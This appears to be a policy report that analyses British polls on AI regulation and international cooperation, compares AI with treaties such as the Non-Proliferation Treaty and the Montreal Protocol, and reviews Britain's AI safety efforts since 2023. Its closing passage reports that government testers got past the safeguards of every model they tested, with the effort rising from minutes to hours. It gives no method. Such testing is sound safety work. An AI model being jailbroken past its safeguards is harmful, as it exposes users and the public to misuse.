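Several newer surveys measure opinions that resemble an expectation of cooperation. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, includes the statement that the international order "is capable of effectively managing global crises". American respondents averaged 5.1 out of 7 on a scale that combined this with two other statements, that international rules help to secure peace and that they have made the world more prosperous. This is only weak evidence that Americans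 expect cooperation on AI. All three statements praise international cooperation, so agreement bias would raise the score. None of them mentions AI, and a person could believe that trade rules have made the world richer and still expect talks on AI to fail.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. Someone who distrusts the United States or China might expect an agreement to fail, or might expect the two governments to make one because neither would trust the other without it.

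In September 2026 YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Growing worry could lead people to expect more cooperation or less, since a frightening technology gives governments a stronger reason to cooperate but also makes falling behind more alarming. Its effect on support for cooperation is also unclear. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky preferred safety much more strongly, but differed little from others on whether rules should be international.

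The Council on Foreign Relations asked foreign policy specialists how they expected countries to govern AI by 2035 (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, 2026). Almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep up with the technology, but they disagreed about nearly everything else. Their forecasts don't show what the public thinks, but if specialists are this divided, "don't know" may be the most sensible answer a member of the public can give.

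A better question would name the countries, the commitment and the date, and would ask separately whether the countries will sign an agreement and whether they will keep to it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China will sign a treaty on testing frontier AI by 2030, and a 50% chance that both would keep to it if they did. The chance that they sign a treaty and both keep to it is then 20%. If a survey asked only whether the two countries will "work together", this person might reasonably answer either 40% or 20%. The two doubts also call for different remedies, because verification would do much more to reassure someone who expects cheating than someone who expects the talks to collapse.

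## What kind of national lead does the public want?

The 7 in 10 people who told Ipsos that Britain should take a leading role may have been thinking of a summit, a law, a team of expert testers or a British rival to ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have published a survey in which people choose among these. Several surveys cover one or two of them, and support is far higher for hosting talks and passing strict rules than for building the world's most powerful AI.

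### Hosting the talks

The best evidence on convening dates from the week of the Bletchley Park summit. In a Savanta poll of 2,060 people across the UK, 76% thought it important for the UK to host the event and 15% did not, according to PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit But Thinks Big Tech Has Too Much Influence*.

PoliticsHome paraphrased the questions instead of printing them, but other results from the poll help to show how readily respondents called things important. Savanta also asked about the attendance of seven large countries, and 78% said it was important for the United States to attend, while 63% said the same even of Brazil. Some respondents would probably have called anything about the summit important, so the 76% may overstate how much people cared about Britain hosting it. Respondents also didn't have to weigh the summit against other ways the government could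 have spent the money.

Many of them also wanted the government to focus on more than safety. Only 18% thought it should focus more on the risks of AI than on the opportunities, while 25% wanted more focus on the opportunities and 46% wanted an equal focus. So at least 58% of the public (76 minus 18) thought it important to host a safety summit but did not want the government to focus more on the risks.

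Support for holding international meetings on AI continued after the summit. *What does the public think about AI?*, a Public First report by Dupont, Baron and colleagues (2024), found that 61% wanted governments and technology companies to hold regular global conferences on AI. Respondents could instead have said that the policy was unnecessary now but might be needed later, so the 61% is a fairly firm answer. But the proposal didn't say who would organise the conferences, so supporters might be happy for another country to host them.

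No pollster appears to have published anything yet on Burnham's plan for the G20. His warning that AI could outpace human oversight is less than a week old; IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) covered it on 1 December. The Manchester Compact would call for measures including independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027* (2026), and similar measures are popular as domestic policy. A poll on the compact's principles would probably find large majorities for them, but would reveal little about whether people want Britain to be the country proposing them.

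### Passing strict rules

The largest majorities are for regulation. *What the UK public thinks about AI* presents the UK AI Compass, a survey of 2,911 adults for which YouGov collected the data in December 2025. In the survey, 85% said the UK needs stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred to rely on voluntary guidelines. Similarly, 78% wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, while 10% would trust the leading companies to manage safety voluntarily. The report advises campaigners on how to win support for regulation, but these questions made people choose between two positions, which reduces the effect of people's tendency to agree with any statement they are shown.

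Most people also accept slower AI development in exchange for effective regulation. In late 2025, English, Posthofen and colleagues asked people in several countries, for YouGov, whether effective regulation mattered more than developing AI freely, even if it slowed AI down. In Britain, 78% chose regulation and 8% chose free development.

None of these questions covers whether Britain should legislate before other countries. Someone may want a strict law but prefer to wait until the EU or the United States has one too. The closest is another question from English and colleagues, on whether Britain should enforce its rules on large technology companies even at the risk of annoying President Trump. 75% said it should, and 9% preferred a lighter touch to improve relations. So most people would accept some trouble with a powerful ally for the sake of regulation. But some respondents may have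 liked the idea of annoying Trump, and the YouGov researchers acknowledge that his unpopularity probably explains part of the result.

People are less sure about the details. In Public First's survey, majorities supported many new rules, yet 56% also agreed that the country should move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. Many respondents must have agreed with both. Either they want carefully considered laws, or they were agreeing with anything that sounded sensible.

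### Supplying expertise

The AI Security Institute may be Britain's best claim to leadership, but few people know much about it. In the UK AI Compass, 54% had no opinion of it, the highest share for any institution in the survey. Its net favourability rating was −8, which means that about 19% saw it favourably and 27% unfavourably, if everyone else took a side.

The people who told Ipsos that Britain should take a leading role were therefore probably not thinking of the institute. If the Ipsos figure comes from September 2023, they can't have been thinking of it, because the government had not yet founded it. They could still have liked the idea of such a body, as 62% of Britons did in the government's survey a month later.

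Independent regulators had a net rating of +26, the best of any institution in the survey. *What the UK public thinks about AI* concludes from this that people want an independent regulator with legal powers rather than the institute as it is. They may well want that, since 78% favour powers to halt risky systems. But the ratings are weak evidence for it, because they compare a familiar kind of body with an institute whose name most respondents didn't recognise.

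Expertise can impress foreign governments without the public noticing it. The researchers also held five focus groups, in which nobody could name a person they trusted on AI. One participant complained that "there's no Brian Cox for AI", referring to the physicist who presents popular science programmes on television.

### Being ahead in the technology

The public is much more divided about whether Britain should build the most advanced AI. Dupont and colleagues gave people two options. Britain could stay at the technological frontier, developing AI rapidly "to ensure it has the world's most powerful systems". Or it could develop AI responsibly, even if this meant slowing down and "letting other countries like China take the lead". Staying at the frontier was chosen by 39% and responsible development by 43%, while 18% didn't know. In a survey of 2,000 people, a four-point gap is at the edge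 of what sampling error could produce, so this is close to a tie. The disagreement also cut across age groups and political parties.

A later survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies how AI affects society, asked a question that measures something different, although the result looks similar. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 38% of 1,928 UK adults surveyed in September 2025 considered it important not to fall behind the rest of the world on AI, even if that meant "lighter rules".

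| | Public First, 2024 | Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A choice between two options | A response to one statement |
| The goal | Having the world's most powerful AI | Keeping up with other countries |
| Cost of pursuing it | Less responsible development (implied) | Lighter rules |
| Cost of giving it up | Countries such as China take the lead | None mentioned |
| Support for the goal | 39% | 38% |

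Carol, the invented shopkeeper in Hull, might choose the frontier in the first survey because she doesn't want China in charge of AI. In the second, she might reject the statement because she wants companies to test their systems properly. She would then count as supporting technological advantage in 2024 and opposing it in 2025, even though she hadn't changed her mind.

Some of the 62% who did not agree with the Ada statement may have been neutral or unsure rather than opposed. In Public First's survey, 43% chose to let others go ahead, which is a stronger commitment than not agreeing with a statement.

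Public First also uses "lead" in almost the opposite sense to Ipsos. Someone who wants Britain to lead on safety would probably choose responsible development, the option in which Britain lets other countries take the lead. So the 43% may include many of the strongest supporters of a British lead on safety.

Many respondents who wanted Britain at the frontier of AI said they feared falling behind economically or depending on other countries, and one woman of 76 said China was already too powerful. A man of 26 made a safety argument for building AI, saying he wanted Britain to keep up so that it could deal with threats. Most on the other side worried about mistakes and unknown risks, though one woman of 55 thought the country had more important issues. When Public First showed people arguments for both sides, they agreed with the two sets about equally.

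Only 10% of the public wanted to speed up advanced AI development in general, while 35% would keep the present pace and 40% would slow it down. Even if all of the 10% were among the 39% who chose the frontier, about three quarters of the frontier's supporters didn't want AI to develop faster. They may have wanted everyone to move at a moderate speed with Britain in front.

### Depending on American AI

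People dislike relying on foreign technology more than they like the idea of winning a race. When the UK AI Compass asked them to choose between two views of American AI, 69% said that relying on it makes the UK too dependent on foreign powers, 15% said it keeps the UK competitive, and 16% weren't sure. Respondents also rated "US AI technology companies" nine points lower, on balance, than "AI technology companies", even though many of the best-known AI companies are American.

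The 69% may not all want Britain to build its own frontier AI, because a country can also reduce its dependence by buying from several suppliers, using models that anyone can download, or using less AI. The survey didn't ask which of these options people would prefer, or how much they would pay. The earlier Ipsos survey for the Tony Blair Institute did mention extra time and money, and found a smaller lead for a British-owned system, 47% to 32%.

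The Ada Lovelace Institute asked whether the government should prioritise supporting British AI companies, even if that meant not using more powerful foreign products. Parker, an associate director at the institute, reports that less than a quarter of people disagreed and concludes that "Sovereignty matters". But Parker gives only the share who disagreed with supporting British companies, and only the share who agreed with keeping up with other countries. If 24% disagreed with supporting British companies and a third took neither side, then 43% agreed, which is not much more than the 38% who agreed with keeping up. Without the full results, readers can't tell whether people care much more about one than the other.

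### How much people trust the government

Polls on trust in the government to handle AI give such different results that almost any argument could find support in one of them.

| Survey | Date | What people judged | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Autumn 2023 | Ability of present and future UK governments to regulate AI effectively | 14% | Not reported |
| Savanta | Autumn 2023 | The government, to develop policies that reduce AI's risks | 38% | 51% |
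| Pew | January to April 2025 | The UK, to regulate the use of AI effectively | 57% | 30% |
| UK AI Compass | December 2025 | The UK government's ability to control AI | 18% | 80% |

The lowest figure comes from YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, which appeared in the same week as Savanta's poll. Public opinion can hardly have moved 24 points in a few days, so the difference must come mostly from the questions and the samples. YouGov asked whether governments could regulate effectively, while Savanta asked about developing policies, which a government can do even if the policies don't work.

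For the same reason, the 18% in December 2025 doesn't show that trust has risen since YouGov found 14%. The 18% is the latest comparable figure, but controlling AI and regulating it are not quite the same task.

The gap between Pew's 57% and the Compass survey's 18% is harder to explain. Pew Research Center asked about trust in the country, which includes its courts, Parliament and regulators, while the Compass survey asked about the government. The difference in wording probably matters, since Compass respondents liked independent regulators best and put Keir Starmer, then prime minister, near the bottom with Elon Musk. Pew also interviewed Britons by telephone, and people often give more positive answers to an interviewer. The government may also have become less popular between the two surveys. Nobody has asked both questions in the same survey, so it is impossible to say how much each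 factor contributed.

### Wanting a lead from a government one distrusts

Many people want the government to act on AI but distrust its ability to do so. In the UK AI Compass, 85% wanted stronger laws and 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so at least 65% held both opinions. Savanta's results imply that at least 27% thought it important for Britain to host the summit and also distrusted the government to deal with the risks.

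One reason is that the main alternative is to leave safety to the companies. YouGov found in 2023 that only 18% of Britons thought technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and only 14% had confidence in governments. A person who trusts neither may still prefer the government, because companies can't pass laws. A policy researcher in one of the Compass focus groups said it "would be surrender" to give up on rules because one had given up on government.

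Distrust of the government can even be a reason to want a law. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, Parker reports. Someone who suspects ministers of making deals that suit AI companies has good reason to want public rules and an enforcer independent of ministers. In the same survey, 89% said it was important that AI be regulated independently.

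The people who trust the government least seem to want laws most. *What the UK public thinks about AI* divides the public into six groups by their attitudes to AI. In the two most distrustful groups, which together make up over a third of the population, only 3% and 10% trust the government to control AI, but at least 94% of each want stronger laws. This doesn't prove that distrust causes the demand for laws. The researchers defined the groups by both trust and concern about AI, and people who are very worried about AI may both want more laws and think that nobody is in control.

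The report's more specific explanation is that people think the government is competent but too close to the industry. Several people in the focus groups said this, but the survey asked about the government's *ability* to control AI, and 48% said they did not trust it at all. Some of them must have meant that ministers are too close to the companies, and others that ministers are not competent enough. This matters for policy because an independent regulator could help with the first problem but would need skilled staff to solve the second.

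People who distrust today's ministers may also hope for better ones, but this probably explains little. YouGov asked about both current and future governments, and only 14% of people had confidence in them. Conservative voters (17%) and Labour voters (13%) hardly differed, though a Conservative government was in power.

Distrust does seem to matter when a policy would give the government more power over ordinary people. In the UK AI Compass, 51% opposed a national digital identity system that might let officials and companies track them, and 35% supported one. Sharing anonymised health records with private companies was also opposed, by 48% to 41%. But the public supported giving the government powers over AI companies by a margin of 68 points. A British lead that restrains companies may therefore keep its support more easily than one that needs people's data, such as a national AI system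 trained on health records.

### Is this peculiarly British?

People in other countries also want strict rules. English and colleagues asked the same question about regulation in several of these countries, and the British majority was the largest by only a small margin.

| Country | Regulate AI even if this slows it down | Enforce rules on big technology companies even if this annoys Trump |
|---|---|---|
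| Britain | 78% | 75% |
| Australia | 76% | 74% |
| Spain | 73% | 65% |
| United States | 71% | Not asked |
| Germany | 59% | 64% |
| Romania | 55% | 43% |

Australians are almost indistinguishable from Britons on both questions. Spaniards feel much more positive about AI than Britons do, yet nearly as many of them want it regulated. (In Spain, Germany and Romania, the second question was about rules enforced by the EU, so respondents there didn't have to imagine their country facing Trump alone.)

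Britons' trust in their own country to regulate AI is also fairly typical. The table gives Pew Research Center's figures for six of the 25 countries it surveyed.

| Country | Trust own country | Trust the EU | Trust the US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 65% | 59% | 30% | 15% |
| Canada | 64% | 57% | 33% | 17% |
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
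| United Kingdom | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |

Across all 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country, two points below the British figure. Trust ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India.

These results help explain why Britons might want someone other than the two AI superpowers to take the initiative. Only 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI, and only 24% trusted China. Low trust in China need not stop people wanting to negotiate with it. In 2023, 73% of Savanta's respondents thought it important for China to attend the Bletchley summit, although several Conservative MPs objected.

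But Pew found that Britons trusted the EU to regulate AI almost exactly as much as they trusted Britain, which doesn't suggest that they think their own country is uniquely fit for the job. Trust in the EU was 63% among people who didn't like Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, and 46% even among those who did. Many people who want a British lead might be content to share it with the EU, although Pew didn't ask about that.

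None of these surveys asked Germans whether Germany should lead on AI safety, or Canadians whether Canada should. If Ipsos asked its question in five or six similar countries and about 70% of people in each wanted their own country to lead, the British result would reflect national pride more than any special role for Britain. Such results would also create a practical difficulty for a coalition of middle powers, because its members can all pass strict laws and train experts but can't all be in charge of the talks.

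## What earlier agreements on dangerous technologies show

Smaller states have led attempts to control dangerous technologies before. Ireland began the campaign for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, Britain wrote an early draft of the ban on biological weapons, and Canada led other governments towards a ban on landmines. The United States took a leading part in a failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control in 1946 and in a very successful agreement on the ozone layer in 1987.

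### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its officials seriously considered giving them up. Consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer doubted that inspections alone could prevent cheating. They proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium and run every nuclear activity with military uses. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed.

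The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan at the UN that June, made it tougher, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). Baruch wanted to punish violators, possibly with an atomic attack, and to prevent Security Council members from vetoing the punishment. The Soviet Union would also have to allow a survey of its resources at the start, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and would have to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

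The Soviet counter-proposal had the opposite fault, because it would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect but left each country to punish violators under its own laws. By the middle of the year, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December, ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the number of bombs in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

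Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and Stalin opposed foreign inspectors anyway. Stalin had already launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Many American officials, for their part, expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little need for a deal. (A wartime joke in Washington was that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase.)

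ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty, even for the good of humanity. But even two governments willing to give up some sovereignty would still have had to agree on who went first. The same difficulty arises with AI. China might think a pause unfair because it would preserve the American lead if everyone obeyed it, and Dodge and Hochberg fear that China could end that lead by secretly breaking the pause.

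The failure also came only 16 months after Hiroshima had shown what an atomic bomb could do. This is only one case, but it is a reason to be cautious about expecting a disaster to bring governments together on AI.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

In 1958 Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, proposed a more modest agreement, under which countries with nuclear weapons would not give them to others and the others would not develop any. The United States was then considering sharing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, and the State Department called the Irish resolution "potentially dangerous", according to the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*.

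Aiken achieved little at first, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*. He had to withdraw his draft and settle for a vote on one paragraph, which stated that peace would be harder to keep if more countries had nuclear weapons. The paragraph passed by 37 votes to none, but 44 countries abstained. Critics in Ireland said that "a tiny country" should leave such matters to the great powers.

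Aiken tried again every year. President Kennedy's administration, which took office in 1961, was more willing to overrule its allies, and the Irish worded that year's resolution to avoid the question of nuclear sharing. The UN General Assembly adopted it unanimously, which was the first time the superpowers had voted the same way on arms control there. Ireland then left the details to the nuclear powers, and seven years of negotiation followed, as a member of the Irish delegation recalled in The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*.

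Under the treaty, members without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1968. Nine countries now have them, with about 12,187 warheads between them, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Of the other four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Fewer countries have the bomb than many people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s.

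According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the superpowers agreed because each could already destroy the other and both gained by keeping the weapons out of other hands. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous systems away from everyone else, without necessarily slowing their own development. Britain was one of the five nuclear powers in 1968, but this time the superpowers might restrict its access.

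Even the superpowers might find restraint harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop giving a country an advantage.

The treaty is now under strain. In May 2026, for the third review conference in a row, its members failed to agree on a final document, as the Arms Control Association reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian sites covered by IAEA inspections. The IAEA's board had earlier found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Even when inspectors can detect a violation, governments have to agree on how to respond.

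### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

In the late 1960s, talks on chemical and biological weapons were stuck. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately and first, which helped break the deadlock, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Britain presented a draft convention in 1969. According to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the Soviet bloc and many neutral countries disliked the separation but eventually accepted it, partly because the United States announced in November 1969 that it would give up its biological weapons whatever other countries did.

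Britain soon lost control of the text. In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of their own. Britain refused to sponsor them and, with Canada, proposed changes within a week, according to press headlines in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but nobody inspects countries to check that they comply. Cold War governments would not let foreign observers into their military sites, according to EBSCO's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972*. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then built up a secret network, Biopreparat, that turned smallpox and Marburg virus into weapons at sites that officially made vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed people nearby. American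 intelligence suspected a leak, but the Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, and the leak was confirmed only after the Soviet Union collapsed, as Pandora Report recounts in *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025).

The convention still has no inspectors. Dando and Whitby (2025) think it will probably need declarations, visits and inspections to be effective, but do not expect them soon.

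This is a warning about AI agreements that consist only of principles, such as the one between Trump and Xi on military decisions. A vaccine plant can hide a weapons programme, much as an ordinary data centre can hide forbidden training. For now, frontier AI is easier to check than biology, but it will become harder if better algorithms let developers use far fewer chips.

### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

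The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries pressed for controls. The science was still uncertain, so negotiators began with partial cuts and made the terms easy to tighten, as The Conversation's *Saving the ozone layer* explains. Members later added more chemicals and moved to a complete phase-out.

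Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid the compliance costs of poorer ones, according to the International Science Council. All 142 developing countries had given up CFCs by 2010. The treaty began with a smaller group, but every country had ratified it by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

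The trade restrictions changed countries' incentives. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, a country got 4 if both countries held back and 5 if it raced while its rival held back. A trade penalty of 2 for racing would cut the 5 to 3. The country would then do better to hold back if it were confident enough that its rival would too, which makes this an assurance game.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report how much of each ozone-depleting chemical their countries make and use. Scientists can also measure the gases in the air, which is how they noticed in 2018 that someone was making a banned CFC again. The protocol has stopped 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the ozone agreements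 with helping to prevent two million cases of skin cancer a year.

Dialogue Earth argues that there is little historical evidence for the common view that public alarm and the invention of substitutes explain this success. In an American poll taken just after the United States signed, ozone loss ranked 14th out of 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents were seriously concerned about it. Governments can evidently agree without strong public pressure, so the large British majorities for regulating AI may matter less to the chance of a treaty than campaigners hope.

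Substitutes clearly helped companies to comply, whether or not they came first. A few companies dominated the industry, and the treaty's timetable let them plan research into replacements. A few companies also dominate frontier AI, but unlike CFC producers, which could sell other coolants, they might have nothing as valuable to sell if they gave up building the most capable AI. Trade measures would also be harder to use. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it can't threaten to impose those restrictions if China refuses to join, though it could offer to lift them if China joined.

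### The Ottawa Treaty, 1997

Canada's then foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, helped to broker a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines without the strongest military powers. In 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty. More than 160 belonged to it in early 2026, according to HillNotes' *The Future of the Ottawa Treaty* (2026), but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. Members mostly report on their own compliance.

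Open Canada reports that landmines killed or injured 6,279 people in 2024, down from more than 20,000 a year in the early 1990s. The drop can't all be due to the treaty, since casualties also depend on how many wars there are and how people fight them.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made the ban look riskier to Russia's neighbours. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and that Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026. It describes this as the largest number of departures from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania planned to start producing mines with Finland (Brussels Signal, 2025). Axworthy had urged Canada to campaign against the departures (*Axworthy ‘deeply dismayed’ as eastern European states propose leaving landmine treaty*, Canadian Press, 2025). The five countries make up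 only about 3% of the treaty's members, but they are among those with the most reason to fear an attack.

A middle-power treaty on AI would also lack the major powers, and their absence would matter more than it does for landmines. Each country that gives up landmines makes some people safer, even if Russia keeps its own. If 160 countries with no frontier AI companies promised not to build superintelligence, they would give up very little and the danger would hardly change.

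### The five cases compared

| Case | Who took the initiative | Great powers | Checks on compliance | Cost of complying | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | United States | The Soviet Union refused | UN ownership and inspection (proposed) | Very high for both superpowers | No agreement, then an arms race |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland, then the superpowers | All five early nuclear powers eventually joined | IAEA inspections | Low for nuclear powers, higher for countries that wanted a bomb | Nine nuclear-armed countries |
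| Biological Weapons Convention | Britain, then the superpowers | Both superpowers joined | None | Low for Britain and the United States | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol | United States, Canada and Nordic countries | All joined | National reports and air measurements | Moderate, with help for poorer countries | Production down 99% |
| Ottawa Treaty | Canada | The United States, Russia and China stayed out | Mostly members' own reports | Low until a neighbour became a threat | Fewer casualties, then five departures |

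### Why a treaty can look more effective than it is

Suppose that 80 out of 100 countries do not want nuclear weapons and the other 20 are tempted. The 80 sign a treaty against them and keep to it. The other 20 do not sign, and five of them build a bomb. No members have a bomb and a quarter of non-members do, but the treaty has changed nothing, because the members would have behaved the same way without it.

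Britain ended its biological weapons programme in the 1950s, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the United States gave up its biological weapons before there was a treaty. The Soviet Union still wanted such weapons and went on making them.

The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also hard to measure. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 statistical studies of whether the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and their findings conflict. Researchers can account for things they can observe, such as a country's military disputes, but not for how much its government secretly wanted a bomb.

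However, what a government wants may depend on the treaty. A country might build a bomb if it thought its neighbour was building one, but not if inspectors regularly visited the neighbour's reactors. It would later seem never to have wanted a bomb, even though the inspections were part of the reason it didn't want one. The example of the 100 countries leaves out this effect, so it shows how a comparison can mislead but doesn't show that treaties are useless.

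The choice of cases can mislead too. People remember successes like the Montreal Protocol and dramatic failures like the Baruch Plan, but forget most of the talks that failed with little notice. So even if three of these five cases count as successes, that doesn't mean AI negotiations have a 60% chance of succeeding.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison mostly raise the same practical obstacles that make people doubt an AI treaty, such as the speed of development and the leading role of private companies. Software is also harder to monitor than uranium. Several of the works warn against simply copying the IAEA, both for these reasons and because the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

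Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful because it lets people borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from plans that failed, and discuss bold proposals more easily. Hatz adds that discovering why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This is true, but if both similarities and differences count in the comparison's favour, it is almost impossible to discredit. People can use history to work out what to ask about a proposed AI treaty, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the treaty would work.

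People who propose AI treaties rely on the precedents to different degrees. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for enforceable rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* more cautiously treats earlier agreements as evidence that similar arrangements are feasible, not that they would achieve their aims with AI.

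Controlling AI chips the way nuclear agreements control uranium avoids some of the difficulty of monitoring software. But hidden chips are harder to find than hidden uranium because they aren't radioactive, and a finished AI model, unlike a bomb, can be copied over the internet.

No earlier case resembles AI in every way. Nuclear weapons are closest to it in military importance, biology in the difficulty of telling peaceful work from dangerous work, and ozone-depleting chemicals in the small number of companies involved.

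### What lasted, and what smaller states contributed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol have held up best. The most powerful countries had their own reasons to join both, other members had some way to detect cheating, and membership brought benefits such as trade or help with civilian nuclear power. The superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but it had no inspectors. The Ottawa Treaty's members joined willingly, but some left when a powerful neighbour outside the treaty became more threatening.

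These cases only partly support the public's doubts about cooperation on AI. In the middle of the Cold War, rivals agreed to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. But that agreement let them keep their own weapons, and the Baruch Plan, which would have taken the weapons away, failed. An agreement for the United States and China to slow their own AI development would be closer to the Baruch Plan.

Ireland contributed a modest idea that both superpowers could accept, and kept proposing it until an American president wanted it. Britain found a way to split a stalled negotiation into parts, and Canada organised the countries that were ready to act. None of them could make a great power join an agreement or comply with it. Ireland was also neutral and had no nuclear ambitions, which are advantages Britain lacks today.

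Ireland's approach also took time. The treaty came ten years after Aiken's first proposal, and Britain will hold the G20 presidency for only one year.

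## What Britain's efforts to lead on AI have achieved since 2023

Since 2023, prime ministers Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham have tried to give Britain a leading role in AI. They have persuaded other governments to study the dangers of frontier AI and some companies to let officials test their models, but they have not persuaded anyone to accept a binding limit, and Britain has not adopted one itself.

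### Bletchley Park, November 2023

A few days before the first AI Safety Summit, Sunak argued in The Irish Times (2023) that governments had to act at once to give people "peace of mind about the risks". His government had just published its own analysis of those risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services. He wrote that some experts feared humanity could lose control of AI completely, but he warned against being alarmist.

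At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that powerful AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Ilott and Leung recall in *Our First Year*. The signatories, who included the United States and China, promised to identify the risks they shared, study them together and develop policies at home, which they accepted might differ between countries. The declaration contained no rules for companies, no deadlines and no penalties, so a government could meet its commitments by attending meetings and funding some research.

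On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met the leading AI companies. They agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The companies had more to do under this agreement, but it too was voluntary. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had still not let the British institute test a model before release. But later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release.

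### The institute that tests models

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and only governments could run tests that required secret national security knowledge. Ministers hoped that the institute's evidence would "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance".

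The AI Security Institute grew quickly. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, a partnership with its Canadian counterpart and plans for an office in San Francisco, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It had also released Inspect, its software for testing models, free of charge, so other governments and companies can run the same tests without asking Britain's permission.

That month the institute published its first results, on five models that it did not name. Simple tricks got past the safeguards of all five. The models could solve basic hacking exercises meant for school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had tested more than 30 models. It had still found a way round the safeguards of every system it attacked, but doing so was getting harder. It took about ten minutes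 for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

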